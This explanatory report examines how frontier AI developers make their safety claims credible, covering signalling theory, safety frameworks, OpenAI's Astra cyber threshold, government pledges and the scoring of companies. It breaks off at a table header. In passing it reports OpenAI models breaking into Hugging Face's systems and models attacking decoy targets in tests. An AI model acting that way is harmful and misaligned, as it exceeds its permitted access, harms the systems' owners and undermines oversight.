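# How AI companies try to show that they take risk seriously, and whether it works

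## What makes a safety claim believable

A safety claim is a statement by an AI company about the dangers of its technology and what the company does about them. For example, a company may say that it tested whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that it would withhold the model if the tests went badly. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, routinely make such claims. They publish safety policies, sign pledges to governments, let outside organisations examine their models, report accidents and occasionally delay a product. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems someone else built, make similar claims. An employer may assure job applicants, for instance, that its screening software treats them fairly.

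Outsiders struggle to check a developer's safety claims because the developer has the test results, internal discussions and unreleased models, while they have mostly what it chose to publish. The developer also gains by seeming careful, since a reputation for caution can bring customers, recruits and lighter regulation. But it can't publish everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A full account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon, or of how a safeguard works, would be useful to an attacker. When a company withholds information, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or itself.

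In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders repair the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". As Ding (2026) observes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the announcement contained both a warning and the news that Anthropic had built a model that could find such flaws, so a competitor could naturally read it as an advertisement. Better wording would not have settled whether that reading was right.

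### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a belief about a company, while trustworthiness is whether the company is in fact competent, honest and likely to do what it promised. Either can exist without the other, and a company can gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their money. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," O'Neill concludes; the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, adds that misplaced trust has value only for people in the business of deceiving others.

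*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as warranted if trustworthiness causes it, which means that the trust would change if the trustworthiness did. The paper is about AI models, but the same test applies to companies. If a developer could quietly dissolve the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities without losing public confidence, that confidence is unwarranted, even while the team is doing good work. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way.

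*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) divides trustworthiness into benevolence, ability and integrity, following management research. Evidence of one may say little about the others. A published set of ethical principles is some evidence that a company has good aims, but no evidence that it has the skill to achieve them, and very little that it will follow through when doing so gets expensive.

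### What each audience needs to know

Most members of the public cannot read a technical evaluation and have no reason to learn how. Brundage and colleagues (2020) compare them to airline passengers, who rely on aviation's laws, norms and institutions and would be foolish to rely on a manufacturer's publicity. The public therefore mainly needs evidence that competent people outside the company are checking, and that the faults they find have consequences.

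Regulators need more detail, and they depend on the companies they regulate to provide it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this. The law leaves companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Regulators therefore need to know whether the disclosures are complete and accurate, and after an accident they need to be able to trace the steps that led to it.

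Customers have narrower questions, such as whether a translation system will keep confidential documents private and who pays if the product fails. Few have the staff to investigate these themselves, and Brundage and colleagues argued in 2026 that a shared independent assessment would spare them the expense of separate investigations. Some insurers cannot estimate the risk of harm from AI either, so they exclude it from coverage altogether.

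Employees see more of a company than any outsider does, though seldom all of it. They need to know what their employer is building, whether they can object safely, and whether managers act on objections. The answers matter to outsiders too, because employees are often the first people able to notice that a company isn't keeping a published promise.

Developers want to know whether their competitors take precautions, since a company that suspects others of cutting corners has a reason to do the same. But a competitor can also use safety information to decide whether to speed up its own research. Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning, which a competitor could respond to by speeding up. This response hurts the laboratory with the most valuable lead the most, so in the model the most advanced laboratories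 keep quiet more often. Paying laboratories to publish leads to more warnings, but in some cases it also makes each warning more likely to prompt a competitor to speed up. The model is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records are not enough to establish whether Anthropic's April announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule.

### Four sources of credibility

A safety claim is more believable when the company has made a sacrifice that an insincere company would refuse to make. Economists call this a costly signal. Delaying a finished model or turning down a lucrative contract may qualify. Any company can easily copy a statement of values, so publishing one is not a costly signal.

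A safety claim can also be checked by someone else, who examines the facts directly instead of inferring the company's motives. The checker needs access, skill and independence, and the claim must be definite enough to check. Even then, checking can fail. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reminder of how hard verification can be, even for a technology much narrower than AI.

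A promise is also more believable when breaking it carries a penalty. Scholars of international relations use the term "tying hands" for promises that hurt the promiser only if broken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could reassure adversaries in this way about its use of powerful AI, and finds that reputation alone is probably not enough, because the gains from breaking the promise could look enormous. Companies face a similar temptation. A developer that promises to stop at a certain danger level will reach that level with its most capable and most valuable model. A fine, a contract or a legal duty gives the developer a reason to keep its promise even if embarrassment may not.

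A record of kept promises is the slowest source of credibility to build. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explains that job applicants enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honest reporting, so they rely on costly signals instead. A frontier developer can earn such a reputation because it releases a new model every few months, and observers can compare what it promised last time with what it did, provided the promise was definite. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to turn the companies' pledges into a list of scored indicators before it could grade them. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, illustrates the problem with looser language: a vendor who sells two kilograms of rice as five soon loses all credibility, but one who sells by the "bushel" can shrink the bushel a little each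 year. A promise of "appropriate testing" similarly lets a developer test less over time without clearly breaking it.

These sources depend on one another. A delay is weak evidence of caution if nobody can confirm that safety was the reason, since engineering problems also cause delays. A penalty deters a company only if it expects someone to notice the breach.

### The signalling condition

Spence's paper shows that a costly act carries information only if it costs less for people who have the quality they are trying to signal. In its example, employers cannot see which applicants are productive. Any applicant can buy education, which teaches them nothing, but each unit costs productive applicants half as much. Unproductive workers are worth a wage of 1 and productive workers a wage of 2, so an applicant gains 1 by being taken for productive. If employers pay the higher wage only to applicants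 with a required amount of education, set between 1 and 2 units, productive applicants buy exactly that amount and the others buy none. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a productive applicant pays 0.75 to gain 1, while an unproductive one would have to pay 1.5 for the same gain.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Let B stand for everything a company gains by being believed. An act separates serious companies from unserious ones only if

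cost to a serious company < B < cost to an unserious company.

Suppose the act costs a serious company 4 and an unserious one 15, and the benefit B is 10. The serious company gains 6 by acting, so it acts. The unserious company would lose 5, so it doesn't, and an observer who sees the act can infer that the company is serious. If B rises to 20, the serious company gains 16 by acting and the unserious one gains 5. Both act, so the observer can no longer tell them apart, even though the act and its costs haven't changed. A signal can therefore stop working just because the market has grown or governments have begun to favour companies that look safe.

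The inequality also shows why expense by itself proves little. An advertising campaign about safety costs a careless company as much as a careful one. Letting an outside expert read the internal test records takes staff time and puts secrets at some risk for either company, but the careless one also has to deal with what the expert finds. Observers should look for actions that are harder for careless companies in this way, and should check that the difference comes from seriousness and not some other quality. A long delay, for example, is easier for a rich developer than for a poor one, however sincere each may be. In Ding's model, a laboratory with a larger technical lead loses more by issuing a warning, so the laboratories that speak up are disproportionately the less advanced ones, which may be no more conscientious than those that stay silent.

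### How far belief should move

Few measures perfectly separate serious companies from unserious ones. Some unserious companies will adopt even a burdensome measure, and some serious ones will decline for their own reasons. An observer can still estimate how likely an adopter is to be serious by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose the observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be serious or unserious. Out of 100 such companies, 50 would be serious. If 90% of the serious companies and 60% of the unserious ones adopt a measure, the adopters are 45 serious companies and 30 unserious ones, so the probability that an adopter is serious is 45/75, or 0.60. If only 10% of the unserious companies adopt it, the probability is 45/50, or 0.90.

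| Serious companies that adopt | Unserious companies that adopt | Belief that an adopter is serious | Belief that a non-adopter is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern in the first row is general. When nearly every company takes a step, taking it raises belief only a little (by 0.10 in that row), while refusing lowers it a lot (by 0.30). Publishing some kind of safety policy is plausibly such a step for a large developer.

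Adopting many weak measures helps less than it may seem. Each measure a company adopts multiplies the odds that the company is serious by the ratio of the two adoption rates, which is 1.5 in the first row and 9 in the second. It would take six of the weaker measures to outweigh one strong one, and only if the six were independent evidence, which six documents from the same communications department are not.

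Adoption rates can also change. Rosenstock applies Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, when British colonial officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it. If investors or regulators begin to reward a particular safety score, companies that care only about the reward will learn to produce it, and the adoption rates in the table's second column will rise toward those in the first.

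### How these ideas entered AI research

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco and had contributors from OpenAI, Google and many universities. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little way to tell whether a company followed them. The report proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements precise enough for evidence and argument to support or disprove them. Its examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an investigator could test, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is hard to test at all. It drew on a method from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers break a large claim such as "this plant is safe" into smaller ones and explain how the evidence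 supports each. Most of the report describes ways to supply that evidence, including outside audits, shared accident reports, tamper-resistant hardware and precise records of computing power. It adds that verifiability is only part of trustworthiness, since a company can report accurately on practices that the people affected by them would reject.

Rosenstock moved the focus from what companies state to everything they visibly do. The paper uses the term *beneficence signalling* for any way developers can convey, deliberately or not, that their technology and methods are good for society. A stated commitment signals this only if companies that make it in fact behave better. Two companies can publish identical principles, one sincerely and one for show, and no reader can tell which is which. So Rosenstock recommends looking for acts that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front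 of a predator shows that it is fit, because an unfit one could not manage the leap. By contrast, some harmless frogs have evolved the bright colours that advertise poison in others. Rosenstock treats how much a signal demands of the sender and how hard it is to fake as two views of the same thing, and doubts that asking companies for more promises is the best use of outsiders' limited leverage. The paper is conceptual and does not test any actual safety measure against this standard.

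Brundage's essay on benignness, written before the US election of November 2024, treated proving that an AI system or its developer is benign as an urgent, unsolved research problem. "Benign" here means posing no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need to know that the developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or through weak security, that its statements about risks and about the uses of its technology are complete and accurate, and that it has no plan to do harm and could not form one without visible warning. This is hard to prove because the same model can be used for harmless and harmful ends, and because the proof may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage took some encouragement from arms control, where inspectors visit nuclear and chemical sites under rules that protect legitimate secrets, and called for trials of similar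 arrangements in the AI industry. Brundage judged that no pre-release testing of models had yet come close to meeting the standard.

In January 2026 Brundage founded an institute, AVERI, to promote independent audits, on the principle that AI companies should not assess themselves, as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In an auditing paper published the same month, he and his colleagues argued that the need is commercially urgent because careful developers pay for real precautions while careless ones make similar claims for less. If the two cannot be told apart, the market rewards the careless. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and his colleagues judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible,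 technically or organisationally.

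## Writing a safety framework that outsiders can check

A safety framework is a public document in which a frontier developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and states what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

These documents consist largely of if-then commitments. As a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment explains, the developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model until they are. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It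 must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. People who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can both accept such a rule, because if it never arrives, the developer has to do little more than test for it.

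Outsiders can hold a developer to an if-then commitment only if they can tell whether the condition has been met and whether the developer then did what it promised. That depends on how the developer writes each part of the framework: the capabilities, the thresholds, the safeguards, and the rules on who decides, who checks and who may amend the document.

### Capabilities and thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A danger must meet five criteria to join the list, including being measurable and being severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An outsider can compare the list with other developers' lists and see whether the company explained what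 it left out. OpenAI did explain why it removed persuasion in 2025, so readers can judge its reasons. It said that the risk didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

With a good threshold, two informed strangers given the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement comes fairly close to this standard. One way to reach that level is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The "High" level for cyberattacks, which ranks below "Critical", is less precise. It covers models that automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or find "operationally relevant" flaws, and experts could disagree about what both phrases mean.

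Putting a number in a threshold doesn't always make it easier for outsiders to check. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress runs at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace before such help, provided automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In a footnote's example, computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain by fitting two years' progress into one. Outsiders can't observe the expected pace, because it is Anthropic's own estimate of what would have happened without AI's help.

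### Safeguards

For each safeguard, a reader can check whether the company wrote "will" or "may", and whether it named a measure that someone could look for. OpenAI clearly requires safeguards for a High model to be in place before release, but its standard for them is vague, since they need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

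Anthropic's policy lists safeguards in two columns, one for the company's own plans and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and controls on access, to more of the ways someone might seek such help. It recommends that the whole industry make a strong case that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal such a model. That would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding grade defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic states that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations, so a reader who mistook them for promises would think the policy much stricter than it is.

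### Who decides, who checks and who can change the rules

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rival models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. An outsider should look for someone who can refuse a release and doesn't answer to the person who wants it. Both companies formally have such people, but neither ordinarily needs their consent to release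 a model.

A safety framework also needs staff to carry it out. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Outside checks often come with conditions. OpenAI will use independent testers "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. It also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were good.

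Anthropic and OpenAI can both rewrite a rule after seeing a result they dislike. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text and a list of differences no later than the day the changes take effect. At OpenAI, amendments go through the same process as other decisions, so the chief executive makes the final decision. Neither company has to give notice before loosening a rule.

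### From test result to release: OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cyberattacks for the first time. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. When OpenAI wrote the threshold in 2025, it had not written the matching safeguard standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

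On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Since the model might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Most readers would probably agree that these results meet the Critical threshold. A sceptic could reply that the threshold requires "many" systems,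 while OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and the framework gives no number for "many".

The decision that Astra's safeguards were good enough is harder to assess, because the framework contained no pass mark. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with decoy targets, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but an outsider could not tell whether refusing 91.5% of requests was enough.

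It is also unclear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale work continued. It did this partly because other OpenAI models had, in a separate incident, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The large run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios had reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework because models were reaching its highest thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

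OpenAI could fairly argue that the isolation and monitoring requirements it introduced in August were the missing standard. If so, it wrote the standard after seeing the result and then judged for itself that it had complied. The framework still had some effect, because OpenAI had publicly named the threshold more than a year earlier. When it admitted that Astra had crossed that threshold, the admission had a definite meaning, and outsiders could ask what followed.

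### How Anthropic's policy changed

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted that the early frameworks of all three companies set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's went furthest by tying its whole plan to those conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next danger level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

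| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Pledges to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Moves full testing from every three months to every six; stops fixing the tests in advance; adds a threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level ahead of time |
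| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Makes promises to delay depend on competitors; adds risk reports and published safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Redefines the automated-research threshold; lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
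| July 2026 | 3.4 | Redefines the automated-research threshold again; requires disclosure of each redaction; guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The 2026 policy contains two firm promises to delay, both for models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other situations, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". These include what is probably the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

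Anthropic justified the change by arguing that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. His objection about broken promises has force even if Anthropic is right about competition. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and people who took a job there because of the pause pledge could not undo that decision when the pledge changed.

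The automated-research threshold has been especially unstable. Anthropic judged on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, according to the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The complete rewrite followed two weeks later. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The reasoning is plausible, but the same threshold also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply and when it must obtain an outside review, so narrowing the definition narrowed those obligations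 too.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's original framework rated models low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards applied, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI release a model rated high once it judges the safeguards sufficient. The old method repeated the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that some thresholds were vague and that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The same problem came up 17 months later with the release of Astra.

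The 2025 version also added a clause under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. This clause is easier to check than Anthropic's promises to delay, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used it. The danger is that each developer could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

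In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind promised that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". It could therefore keep the promise by adding protocols, without pausing anything. That version also did not specify which safeguards applied at each threshold, though the company intended to add this later. Google DeepMind has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and models used inside the company.

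### The July 2026 review

On 7 July 2026 NPR carried WBUR's radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). It covered a third-party review, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

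| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Main findings on the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Comparatively detailed, with commitments to outside audits; weakened its pause pledge |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Weakened its pause pledge; leaders can override the safety group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Broader coverage; weakened its pause pledge; unclear who can stop a release |
| Meta | D+ | C- | More detail on how it identifies risks; weakened its pause pledge; needs auditing |
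| Z.ai | D- | D- | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | No procedure links crossing a threshold to a release decision |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | F | F | Needs to publish a full framework |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger levels, and that some now made pausing depend on competitors. But Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. Nobody can reproduce the difference between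 a C and a C+, because the weighting is discretionary and the grading is confidential. The finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the grades. Anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts, and Anthropic's texts support it.

### Should a framework be hard to change?

Developers have some good arguments for keeping their frameworks flexible. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late and to leaving out some basic techniques. It also decided that an early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, was too low to justify the stronger safeguards it triggered. A company that could never correct such mistakes would waste effort on the wrong dangers, and might write only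 vague rules to avoid being bound by them.

A promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive is a weak signal of care, because a careless company loses little by making it. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commercial pressure will predictably weaken commitments when companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, even if nobody is negligent.

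The argument for flexibility is strongest for test methods and technical safeguards, where knowledge changes quickly. It is much weaker for the rules on who must approve a release, what the company must publish and how it may amend the framework, because these don't depend on science that is still developing. A developer could apply stricter rules immediately but apply looser ones only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change. It could still correct a bad threshold, but it couldn't use the correction to release a model that had just crossed the old one. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework contains such a rule.

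## Making pledges to governments and being scored on them

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree to, but it can't edit a pledge to a government alone, because several companies sign the same text. Leading AI developers have signed three such pledges: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. All three are voluntary, and no company pays a fine for breaking them. Signing is about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one, so a signature is weak evidence that a company takes risk seriously. Its actions in the following months are better evidence, if outsiders can see them.

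### The first two rounds

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour with outsiders' help, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

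An outsider could check little of this. The document was three pages long and had no deadlines, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies. Only the commitment on public reports required them to publish anything. In July the promises applied only to models more powerful than anything yet released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing new models that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

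At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This more international group included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

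The promise to publish was easy to check because it had a deadline and anyone could look for the document. In July 2026, more than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had still not published a framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check, since each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Some signatories now make a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition the Seoul text did not contain.

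### Scoring 16 companies on the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, is the fullest attempt to check whether the 2023 signatories kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. A company got 1 if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

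One indicator is "Empower trust and safety teams". The researchers required a company to identify such a team publicly and to show in its documents that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, by building safety assessments into their preparations for launching a model and authorising their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI scored 0 on this indicator, although it had the highest total. The original pledge does not define "empower", so other scorers could reasonably have set a different standard.

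The companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, for a score of 83.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Apple had signed ten months after the September group, so it had only about five months to produce evidence before the researchers stopped collecting it.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
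| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for safety work on advanced AI. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were the only companies to score at least 60%. The gap between early and later signatories largely reflects this difference between members and other companies, because the July 2023 group consisted of the six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Most forum members also earned a point for their membership, since one indicator rewards belonging to a body that shares information about risks.

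The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so this commitment was a poor fit for them.

### What a zero means

A company may score zero because it did not do what it promised, or because it did but never said so publicly. A zero is stronger evidence that the company did not do the work if it would have had a reason to publish that work.

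A company with excellent defences around its model weights might keep quiet about them, because a detailed description would help a thief. It could probably disclose something, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, but silence is only modest evidence of neglect. A company that rewards people for reporting flaws, by contrast, has good reason to advertise the scheme, because it attracts reports only if people know about it. The average score for that commitment was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. These results arguably reflect worse on the companies than the lower figure for model weights.

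High scores can be misleading too. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but the researchers gave the points even to the half that made no models producing either. The average among the eight that did was 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

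The scores also don't show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have wanted to do that anyway to sell the models. The 53.3% is the share of promised actions for which the companies had published adequate evidence by the end of 2024, not the share of promises they kept.

The researchers recommend that future pledges state exactly what would count as success, assign each promise to the kind of company it suits, and require public evidence. For example, they suggest that six months after signing, each company report publicly what it did about each commitment and whether it would have done the same without the pledge.

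### The AI Safety Index

Scoring companies on one pledge leaves out whatever they did not promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader. It includes the Seoul commitments as one of 37 indicators, and others cover subjects such as test results, whistleblower protection and military work. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave its reviewers a file of evidence on each company. The reviewers graded the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than a curve. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area. It then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

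The table gives the grades for every area except safety frameworks. "Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for keeping far more capable future systems under human control.

| Company | Score | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
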